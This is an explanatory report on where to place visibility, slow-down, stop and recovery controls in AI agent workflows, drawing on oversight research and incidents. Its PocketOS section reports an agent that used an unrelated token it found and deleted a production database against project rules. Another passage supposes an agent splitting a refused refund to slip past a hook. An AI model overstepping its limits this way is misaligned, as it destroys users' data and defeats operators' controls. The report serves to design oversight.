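# Where to Put Visibility, Slow-Down, Stop and Recovery Controls in AI-Assisted Workflows

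## The four kinds of control and the points where they can act

In an AI-assisted workflow, an AI system carries out some steps and people or ordinary software carry out the rest. Customer support is a common example. A customer writes in, a language model works out what the customer wants, a program looks up the order, and a reply goes out. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* gives issuing refunds and updating support tickets as examples of actions that software can take in this setting.

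Actions of this sort have side effects, which are changes outside the model. Money leaves an account, an email reaches a customer, a database loses a record. The people who run the workflow need ways to see the work, slow it, halt it and repair the damage, and each need has its own kind of control:

- A visibility control is anything that shows people what the system plans, does or has changed, such as a log or a preview of a payment.
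- A slow-down control limits how fast, how widely or how soon automated actions take effect. A cap on payments per hour is one, and so is a ten-minute delay before an email leaves.
- A stop control halts automated steps. Some stops are planned: at an approval gate the workflow continues only if a person or an automated reviewer agrees. An emergency stop is unplanned.
- A recovery control is anything that people prepare in advance so that they can undo or repair the effects of an error. It may allow a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, or a compensating action, which offsets something that nobody can undo, as a correction email does.

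Showing bad payments on a dashboard does not recover the money, and a stop button is of little use to someone who does not know that anything is wrong. A workflow's exposure is the number or value of wrong actions that can take effect before anyone halts them. It depends on how soon people notice an error, how fast the actions go out and how promptly the stop works.

### A refund desk

In this hypothetical example, a refund desk receives 1,000 requests over a ten-hour day. The AI reads each request, looks up the order, decides, issues payment, emails the customer and updates the ledger. The average refund is $60, and 2% of the decisions are wrong. Staff can carefully examine 150 cases a day.

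Requests therefore arrive at about 100 an hour, and the AI makes about 20 wrong decisions over the day. The organisation can carefully examine 15% of the requests. The other 850 go through with only whatever other controls it has in place.

Anthropic reserves the word "workflow" for systems in which code fixes the path in advance, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. In this report, an AI-assisted workflow can be either or a mixture, and the desk could run either way. The difference affects where a control can go. If code fixes the sequence of the desk's six steps, a designer can put a gate between the decision and the payment, and every case will pass through it. An agent might look up the order twice, or pay before it has read the whole request, so the gate has to attach to the payment itself, whenever it happens.

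### How an agent acts

An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. A harness is an ordinary program around the model that executes these actions and can allow, delay or refuse them. A tool call is a single action that the model asks the harness to execute.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task and the available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

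On the refund desk, the model would output a request for the order record, and the harness would fetch it. The model would then output a request for a $60 payment, the harness would send the instruction to the payment system, and the confirmation would come back to the model as text. The model has no direct access to the bank account, because every side effect first passes through conventional software. Most of the controls belong in that software.

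Anthropic's documentation for its agent software makes the same division between the model, which chooses which tools to call, and the operator, who controls whether the calls run. Operators can attach their own code (hooks) before a tool runs, after it returns and when the agent finishes. If a hook refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal blocks one action but does not stop the run, so an agent refused a $600 refund could try two $300 refunds unless the rule covers the total.

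A rule in the harness is also more reliable than a rule in the agent's instructions. When a session grows long, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, which may drop specific instructions from early in the conversation. Anthropic advises operators to keep lasting rules in a file that the software adds to every request, but the model still has to follow them. A hook runs outside the model's context, so it applies to every call in the same way, however long the session. This matters most for overreach, which is when an agent acts beyond the task it was given. For example, the refund agent might also cancel the customer's subscription.

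The harness does not always control every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits file and network access, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Anyone judging whether a control is well placed therefore has to check each tool separately.

### Agreeing, watching and reviewing

"Human in the loop," the usual phrase for a person's role in a workflow, covers arrangements that have little in common. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and they can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch.

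Baum and Laux illustrate the break with an older scale of automation levels. At level five, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step, but they argue that it changes the kind of role the human has. At the refund desk, if payments wait at a gate for a clerk's click and the clerk goes to lunch, they queue up and no customer gets any money. With a switch that lets each payment go out after ten minutes unless the clerk cancels it, the clerk's absence means that every customer gets paid, including those who shouldn't be.

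In this scheme, a mandatory sign-off is still a gate no matter how routine it becomes. However, approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests, can make a gate ineffective even if it looks sound on a diagram.

Review also needs to be distinguished from approval. Aalto University's course text *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* states that "review checks quality, while approval preserves authority". Its example is a support assistant that can create tickets. If the system creates a ticket as soon as the model mentions one, the system has made an operational decision, whereas the operator makes that decision if the system prints a draft and asks for confirmation. Either function can happen without the other. A manager can approve a refund without reading the case, which preserves authority but checks nothing, and an analyst can carefully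 review last week's refunds without having any power over them.

A human check is a moment when a person inspects the work so far, for either purpose. Some writers call this a checkpoint, but that word is better kept for a saved state that a run can return to.

### Five points

No organisation can have a person oversee every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this as given for agents that carry out long chains of actions, and recommends that people make decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A workflow has five such points.

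**On the plan.** Before the work begins, people can set limits, read what the system proposes to do, and easily make changes. But plans lack detail. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in an action's arguments. The plan "Refund the order, then email the customer" doesn't show whether the refund is $60 or $600.

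**Before an action.** The harness has a specific tool call, with the payee and amount filled in, and can still refuse it without affecting anything outside the system. If the action is irreversible, the agent has to ask for approval at this point, because a person asked afterwards is only being notified and can no longer prevent it.

**During a run**, a person or a program can watch the work and pause, slow or halt it between actions. Automatic limits also work here, with some overshoot. Anthropic's software can end a run at a spending cap, but it can count the cost of a model response only after the response arrives. The total can therefore exceed the cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

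**After an action but before others rely on it.** The system has produced a result that is still waiting somewhere, such as an email in an outbox or a payment in the evening batch. A clerk who pulls a wrong payment out of the batch at five o'clock has prevented it, even if the AI made the decision at nine in the morning. Baum and Laux make the general point that an intervention must be possible before the output takes effect, no matter how many hours after the decision it comes.

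**After release.** The customer has the money and has read the email. People can no longer prevent errors in this case, but they can repair them and change how the system handles later cases.

| Point | What people can see on the refund desk | What can slow or stop the work | What helps recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plan | The refund rules and the proposed steps | A maximum refund; rejection of the plan | An agreed way to correct each step |
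| Before an action | The exact payee and amount | An approval gate | A record of the account before the change |
| During a run | Payments per hour and the running total | An hourly cap; an emergency stop | A list of finished and unfinished steps |
| After an action, before others rely on it | The queued payment and the draft email | A hold on the queue | Removal of the queued item |
| After release | Complaints and bank records | A halt on further cases | A repayment request; a correction email |

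Some evidence suggests that people who oversee agents already divide their effort along these lines. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found four forms of oversight: setting limits before delegating, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing the output afterwards. The developers talked most about reviewing the output. They rarely watched a run as it happened, and some who stepped in found it hard to put the agent back on course. One described having to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

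The study is small, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, and Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that these questions partly shaped the sequence they found. It is harder to explain through the questions why the developers did so little live monitoring. The researchers suspect it was because the tasks they handed over were small and quick, and people in charge of longer runs may behave differently.

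### Older ideas about stopping and watching

People faced a version of this problem in factories long before there were computers. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda developed a power loom that stopped by itself when the weft thread broke. His successors at the car company turned the idea into a principle called jidoka, which Toyota translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects an abnormality stops, and a worker who notices one can pull a cord to stop the line. A board called the andon then lights up to signal the problem. Nobody has to watch the machines, because people respond only when something is wrong. According to Toyota's description of its plants, work resumes only after somebody has resolved the problem.

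Jidoka puts the power to stop close to the fault and combines the stop with the signal, and both features carry over well. Detecting faults is harder on the refund desk. A broken thread is obvious, but a $60 refund to a customer who did not qualify clears the bank just as a proper one does. Automatic stops can catch a refund larger than the order or a second payment for the same item, but they will miss a bad judgement that breaks no rule. Toyota advises doing the work by hand first, learning what an abnormality looks like, and only then building the detection into the machine.

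The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the theory of supervisory control for highly automated systems, where a person oversees a computer that operates a process. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the supervisor's five functions (plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn) to agents. Planning and teaching happen before the run, when someone writes the task and its limits. Monitoring and intervening happen during the run, and learning happens afterwards. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that monitoring is the weakest of the five, because attention drifts and because anyone who follows every action loses the benefit of delegating. They therefore recommend shifting effort to the stages before and after the run, and fixing conditions in advance for when the agent must call a person in. Their argument is philosophical and they did not test it,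 but it fits what the developers in the interviews were already doing.

People who only watch automation also become worse at taking over from it, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem in process plants and flight decks. Skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced after months of monitoring. An operator who must take over in an emergency also lacks context. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Trying harder does not solve the problem, because people can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour, a limit Bainbridge draws from vigilance experiments.

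That last figure does not transfer directly to the refund desk, where a new case appears every 36 seconds and 49 out of 50 are fine. The loss of skill probably does transfer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities people need to oversee agents. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use and from developers' accounts of their own experience, so the size of the effect for agents is still unclear.

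Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended an automatic shutdown with no human takeover. This would not work for an aircraft in flight, but it often would for a refund desk, since most customers can wait an hour for a $60 refund.

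## Mapping the workflow and finding the steps that are hard to undo

Anyone placing controls in a workflow first needs an inventory of every step, the tools each step can use, and the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) it can reach. A step can often reach much more than it needs. If a refund agent can open a folder containing a key to the payroll system, the inventory should include payroll. Where an agent chooses its own order of steps, the inventory needs an entry for each kind of action that its tools and credentials allow.

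Each line then gets a rating on four questions:

- How hard would the action be to undo, and who could undo it?
- Whom would an error affect?
- How soon would somebody notice the error?
- How fast could the error repeat?

The answers can affect one another. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, reports that most damage to systems was local and reversible, but nine of the 11 most severe cases had reached the shared project or something outside it. When damage is discovered late, the backups needed to repair it may also be gone. Railway, a cloud hosting company, keeps daily backups for six days and weekly backups for 27, according to its documentation page *Backups*. If a database owner notices an error on the tenth day after it occurs, every remaining daily backup contains the error, and the newest clean backup may be a week older than the error.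 Most people notice damage at once, but in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which covers 290 reports of file damage, about a tenth of the users whose reaction is known found out only later.

### Degrees of reversibility

"Can we undo it?" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

- R0, no effect: the action changes nothing outside the model.
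- R1, restorable: someone can put the earlier state back exactly.
- R2, compensable: a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost.
- R3, hard to recover: repair takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. Changes to access rights fall here.
- R4, irreversible: for example, a disclosure, or the destruction of the only copy.

They suggest that an agent can act alone on R0 and R1, needs approval or a pre-approved budget for R2, needs approval every time for R3, and never acts on its own for R4.

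R1 requires that the earlier state was recorded in full, that whoever is acting can already restore it without another person's help, and that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An undo button alone is not enough, and a log of old ledger values meets only the first condition. Restoring a saved copy can also erase later work. In eight trials where another person edited a file after the agent did, restoring the whole saved copy erased that person's edit every time. If the refund desk restored the morning's ledger to remove one bad entry, it would lose the afternoon's good ones.

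Other schemes classify reversibility differently. *POLAR* (2026) scores actions from 0 to 1: an action with an exact inverse scores its full weight *w*, an action that people can only compensate for scores *w* × (1 − loss), and a side effect outside the system scores zero. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, treating drafts as fully reversible and the movement of funds as irreversible. By Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, however, a refund that has reached the customer is closer to R3, because the organisation can ask for the money back and some customers will return it. This difference has little effect on where to put controls, since on either view a person should agree before the money moves.

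### Rating the call and not the tool

These ratings depend on how a tool is used, so its name is not enough to determine them. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk tiers to individual calls, meaning the tool together with its arguments. An unsent draft email gets a low tier, and an email to an outside recipient gets a higher one. Sometimes the software needs information beyond the arguments. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), the recipient's address determines the reach of an email, but the reach of a rescheduled meeting depends on who is invited, which the software has to look up.

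Permissions and surroundings matter as much. Fortune (2026) reported the case of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was updating a website with Anthropic's coding agent. A setup mistake on a new laptop confused the automation about which systems were real. What should have been a clean-up of duplicates erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. (Grigorev got the data back with help from the cloud provider's support staff.)

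The order of calls can also change a rating. Reading a customer's file is harmless in itself, but an agent that has read it can put the contents into its next email. Waghmare and Sufi applied a gate to recorded agent runs. Once a session had read data, the gate raised any outgoing call to R4 unless the destination was on an approved list. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attack runs where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. It would have added nine extra approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible leak, so it may not apply to a workflow without web access.

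A tool's own safety labels can't replace this work. For 118 of 481 tools, the class implied by those labels differed from the one in Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry. It is safer to rate a tool by the worst call it permits and lower the rating only for a narrowly described type of call, such as "pays the original card, no more than the order total". "Doesn't look suspicious" is too vague. The refund desk's inventory would therefore have one line for refunds to the original card and another for refunds to a new account, although the same payment tool makes both.

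### From ratings to controls

The ratings determine which control is worth having at each step:

- If nobody can undo the action, put an approval gate before it.
- If people can undo it reliably, prepare and test the undo, and save the reviewers' attention for something else.
- If an error can repeat fast, limit the rate or the total.
- If errors surface late, add visibility, such as a daily sample of cases or an alert on unusual totals.

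A step can need several of these at once. A limit reduces the exposure by lowering the number of wrong actions per hour, and visibility reduces it by shortening the time until somebody stops them.

Here are the illustrative ratings for the refund desk. Every step runs about 100 times an hour, so the table leaves speed out.

| Step | What it can reach | How hard to undo | Whom an error affects | When an error surfaces | Control |
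|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Support inbox, read only | Nothing to undo | Nobody yet | At the decision, if at all | A log |
| Look up the order | Order database, read only | Nothing to undo | Nobody yet | At the decision, if at all | A log |
| Decide | The case file | Easy until the payment | Nobody yet | Only if someone reviews the case | A daily sample |
| Issue payment | Payment system | Easy while queued; then the customer has to repay | The organisation | Late, because overpaid customers seldom complain | A cap; a gate for large or unusual refunds |
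| Email the customer | Mail account, any address | Impossible once sent | The customer, or a stranger | When someone replies | A hold in the outbox; a gate for unusual messages |
| Update the ledger | Ledger, with write access | Easy with a correcting entry | Accounts staff | At reconciliation | A record of the old value |

The email is the least reversible step. A clerk can pull a payment from the evening batch, and some customers will return the money even after the batch has gone, but once a customer has read an email, the clerk can only send a correction. A wrong email usually does less harm than a wrong payment, which is why the inventory records reversibility separately from whom an error affects. The email can also make a payment error harder to fix. If it goes out at nine in the morning and a clerk pulls the payment at five, the customer has a written promise of money that isn't coming.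 Holding the email until the batch has gone avoids this.

The AI makes 20 wrong decisions a day. If all of them are refunds that should not have gone out, the unchecked loss is 20 × $60 = $1,200 a day, or $120 an hour. If nobody notices for five working days, the loss is $6,000.

If applied strictly, the rule would require staff to approve all 1,000 emails a day, when they can carefully examine only 150 cases. The desk has to change the email step's rating instead. If an email waits in the outbox for a few hours, staff can still cancel it during that time. A fixed template, sent only to the address on the order, removes most of the ways the message could go wrong, and people can then approve only the messages that depart from it.

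### Singapore's guidance on approval

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, takes a similar approach. It treats reversibility as one of the factors that determine how bad an error would be, and contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily move, with one that emails outside parties. IMDA asks organisations to define which actions need human approval and suggests four kinds:

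- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

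Unusual behaviour is worth adding, because an inventory of expected steps cannot include it. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action by default if the approval process fails, for example because the supervisor cannot be reached.

Read literally, the entry on irreversible actions would require approval for every payment and email, which is 2,000 approvals a day on the refund desk. Elsewhere, IMDA gives the example of a payment "above a predefined amount", which an organisation following the guidance still has to set.

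One company in the framework, Dayos, rated every type of IT support ticket by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

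The question about realistic review is worth copying because it exposes gates that nobody has time to staff. Some ratings are debatable. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in R3. An administrator can revoke access, but the person who had it may already have read the files. The case study reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for any tier, so it is evidence that a company can run such a scheme, not that the tiers are right.

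In IMDA's account of Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, the rating depends on the specific call. By default, the agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. Approval for a shell command can last for the whole project. If a later command resembles an approved one but adds something riskier, such as an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

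### How often people build a gate

Published workflows rarely contain an approval gate. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) studied 6,003 public templates from n8n, an open-source platform on which users connect apps and AI models in a visual editor. The sample includes only templates that contain a language model and excludes duplicates and placeholders.

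Each template is a file that records the steps and the connections between them. Tang and colleagues wrote a program that labelled each step as a language model, an external action, workflow logic or a human control. The program then followed the connections from each language model for up to six steps to check whether the model's output could reach an external action and which steps came in between.

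| What stands between the model and an external action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |
| Workflow logic only | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable language model step | 372 | 6.20% |

In 68.32% of the templates, output reaches an external action directly or through logic alone. Among templates with a path to an external action, about 4% place a person between the output and the action.

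Workflow logic can mean anything from a careful rule to a formatting step. In one invoice template that Tang and colleagues examined, code repairs the model's output, checks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records, and ambiguous cases go to a person on Slack. The design is thoughtful, but they point out that the automatic checks mostly catch malformed or duplicate data. An amount that the model misread can pass them all.

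The 2.78% could be too low or too high. The program counted only explicit signs of human control, such as "wait for approval", and ignored words like "review" and "confirm", so it may have missed some gates. It also counted a whole template as gated if even one path had a gate. A manual audit of 200 templates supported the program's labels.

Workflow files also do not record what happened when someone ran the workflow, whether a reviewer read anything before clicking, or whether the company has an approval step in another system, so no program can extract this information from them. Public templates include many tutorials and demonstrations, and a business may add a gate before using one. "External action" covers everything from a Slack message to a database write, and Tang and colleagues did not rate how hard each would be to undo. Their figures show that gates are rare in the designs people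 share and copy, but not how many businesses let a model take irreversible actions unchecked.

### The PocketOS deletion

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents and traces 27 to high-impact actions that would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope in a human process. Researchers staged 89 of the 199 incidents as attacks, so 27 in 199 is not a rate for ordinary use. A well-documented case of the same kind happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026.

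The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the company's systems. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds. This also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

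| Moment | What a control could have done there |
|---|---|
| The credential fails in staging | Paused the run and shown a person the problem |
| The agent searches for a token | Kept the token out of reach, or limited it to web domains |
| The agent requests the deletion | Held the request at an approval gate that displayed the volume's name and contents |
| Railway receives the request | Delayed the deletion |
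| The backups go with the volume | Preserved a separate copy that PocketOS could restore by itself |

Neither an emergency stop nor an hourly cap would have prevented the deletion, which took a single request and nine seconds. The agent made that request despite project rules telling it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, a vendor's article based on an interview with Crane, cautions that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened and recommends session logs instead.

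A gate based on tool names would probably have missed the request as well. The agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, and the danger was entirely in the arguments and the token. The route also mattered, because Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume, while a deletion through its programming interface (API) took effect immediately. A Railway employee had explained this difference to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread about a deletion on 13 April.

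PocketOS got its data back. Crane first restored the three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his 27 April message that the company had recovered the data. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact.

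Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, confirms that the customer has recovered all its data and explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. But by Waghmare and Sufi's test, the deletion was not restorable when the agent made it, because PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help.

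Crane wrote that customers could not restrict Railway's tokens at all. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to a workspace or a project, but conceded that the setup process did not make this option obvious. Those limits control where a token works, not which operations it can perform, so a token limited to the production project might still have deleted that project's volume.

Railway has since changed the API so that deletions wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard, and it delays the deletion of backups too. It also promised to review how customers choose a token's scope. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The same request would now be reversible for two days, which is long enough for a company whose customers complain the next morning, but deleting a database that somebody opens once a month is still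 irreversible in practice.

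## Spacing human checks along a long run

Even when every irreversible step has a gate, most of a long run may go unwatched. An agent might take 30 reversible steps as it searches, drafts, edits and recalculates. Someone who checks only at the end may find that step three was wrong and that the next 27 steps built on it. Checking after every step could catch the error sooner, but it might take as much work as doing the job by hand.

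*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the placement of human checks as a scheduling problem in which the aim is a correct result in the least time.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

They began by watching eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, people mostly followed the same pattern:

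- **Confirm:** compare the result with what they wanted.
- **Diagnose:** if it looks wrong, go through the steps in order until they find the first bad one.
- **Correct:** tell the agent what it should have done.
- **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. The exceptions included two document trials in which people downloaded the file and fixed it themselves because the errors were small. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

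### The model

In this model, each step has some probability of succeeding if every earlier step succeeded. After the first error, all later work counts as wrong until somebody corrects the error. The chance that a run is still correct is therefore the product of the step success rates. For ten steps at 90% each, that is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Suppose a person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If the costs are the same at every step, the expected time from there to a correct finish is:

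*T(i, j)* = confirm + *P* × *V(j)* + the sum, for each *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of *F(m)* × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + *V(m − 1)*]

*P* is the chance that every step up to *j* went right, and *F(m)* is the chance that step *m* was the first to go wrong. *V* is the expected time from a verified step onwards with the remaining checks in the best places. The person always spends time on the confirmation. If the work is right, the run continues from *j*. If it is wrong, the person inspects each step up to the first bad one and corrects that step, the agent repeats everything from there to *j*, and the run continues from the last good step.

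The program works backwards from the end of the run, where there is always a check and no work remains once it passes. One step before the end, the next check can go in only one place. Two steps before the end, it can go in either of two places, and the program keeps the better one. By the time it reaches the start, it has found the best place for the next check from every point where a run might continue. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program recalculates for the remaining steps.

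Zhou and colleagues leave correction time out when they compare schedules, because somebody has to correct every error whenever it comes to light.

### A two-step example

Suppose a run has two steps, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of effort. Let *V* be the expected effort remaining once step one is verified, and *T* the expected effort for the whole run. Either can appear on both sides of an equation, because a corrected step can fail again.

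At 90% success per step:

- **One step left:** *V* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *V*), so *V* = 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.33.
- **Check only at the end:** *T* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *T*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33) = 1.69 + 0.1*T*, so *T* = 1.88.
- **Check after each step:** *T* = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *T*) = 2.4 + 0.1*T*, so *T* = 2.67.

At 50% success per step:

- **One step left:** *V* = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + *V*), so *V* = 4.
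- **Check only at the end:** *T* = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + *T*) + 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 4) = 4.25 + 0.5*T*, so *T* = 8.5.
- **Check after each step:** *T* = 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + *T*) = 4 + 0.5*T*, so *T* = 8.0.

The reliable agent does better with one check and the unreliable agent with two. The two schedules take the same amount of time at a success rate of about 61.8%. These figures exclude the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes equally long under both schedules.

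The paper's prose differs slightly from its equation. In the prose, the run continues from the corrected step, as if the correction were sure to work. That lowers the figures to 1.69 and 2.40 at 90%, and to 4.25 and 4.00 at 50%, but the better schedule is the same in each case.

### Why reliable agents need fewer checks

An extra check takes time on every run but saves time only on runs that have already gone wrong, so it becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task at different per-step success rates. At 70% or below, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final one was left.

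*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of thumb from a simpler model, in which the agent responds to a failed check by repeating all the work since the last accepted point. Suppose a check takes *c* times as much effort as a step, and each step fails with a small probability *e*. If there is a check every *k* steps, checking adds *c/k* to the effort per step and expected rework adds roughly *e* × *k*. The total is smallest when *k* is about √(*c/e*). If a check takes as much effort as two steps and 2% of steps fail, the best interval is about ten steps. If errors become four times rarer, the best interval only doubles, to about 20 steps.

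A test of this calculation used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. When each check counted as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the intervals that used the fewest calls overall were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. The checker was a program that never made a mistake, so the test supports the interval calculation but not its use with human reviewers.

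The rule also holds only if a check takes the same time however much work it covers. If a reviewer has to read every step, so that ten steps take ten times as long as one, longer intervals save no reading and lead to more rework. Zhao and colleagues show that the best interval in that case is a single step. For real reviewers, checking time probably grows with the amount of work, but less than proportionally. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with users, each confirmation took 38% less time when people checked along the way, because they had less to consider at once.

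On the illustrative refund desk, each of the 1,000 daily requests is a separate run, since a wrong decision about one customer does not normally spoil the next. An extra check in the middle of every case would add 1,000 checks a day to save some rework on about 20 cases, and staff can carefully examine only 150 cases a day.

This changes if the agent reuses its notes on how to apply the refund rules, because one misreading could then affect every later case. If all the desk's errors were of this kind, the chance of a run with no errors would fall to about half after 34 requests, or 20 minutes' work. Checking the notes early in the morning would therefore be much more useful than checking them at five o'clock.

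### The experiment with 48 users

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people, each of whom supervised simulated agents in three domains: online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. The runs had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step, so the chance of a flawless run was about a third in each domain. Every participant did each task type twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The error was in the same place both times, and the researchers varied the order.

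| Result | Change with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Completion time, all domains | 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (−13.54%) |
| Shopping | −17.44% |
| Image editing | −7.46% |
| Overcooked | −15.64% |
| Error early in the run | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the run | +4.5% |

Afterwards, 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference.

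The time saving probably overstates what an organisation would get. The 144 timed pairs appear to include only runs that contained an error, leaving out each participant's one error-free trial. Extra checks can only add time to an error-free run, and at the experiment's success rates, about a third of runs would be error-free. The participants' preference has a similar weakness, because they met an error in six of their seven trials.

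Users spent most of their time waiting, since execution took up 78% of an average trial, and the model counts all the agent's rework as time the user loses. Someone who answers emails while the agent works loses less time to a long redo, but each check then interrupts their other work, and the model has no term for that interruption.

The experiment compared the model's schedule with only one alternative, but Zhou and colleagues also simulated checks at random steps. In the simulation, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule, which had the same number of checks. Getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than choosing the exact steps.

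### Checking more at the start

The advantage for early errors suggests putting more checks near the beginning. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach that conclusion from a different model, in which the agent gradually drifts from what the person wants and each review covers the whole document so far. Later reviews therefore take more effort, and in the best schedule the gaps between reviews start short, then stay the same or grow. If every review took the same effort, the best gaps would be almost equal.

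Their tests support this only weakly. AI models played the writer, the human reviewer and the judge. On 40 literature reviews built in ten stages, checks after stages 1, 4 and 9 scored 5.06 out of 10, and evenly spread checks after stages 2, 5 and 8 scored 5.01, a difference well within the margin of error. No checks at all scored 3.93. Early checks took less reviewing work, but mainly because the researchers measured that work by how much of the draft existed at each review.

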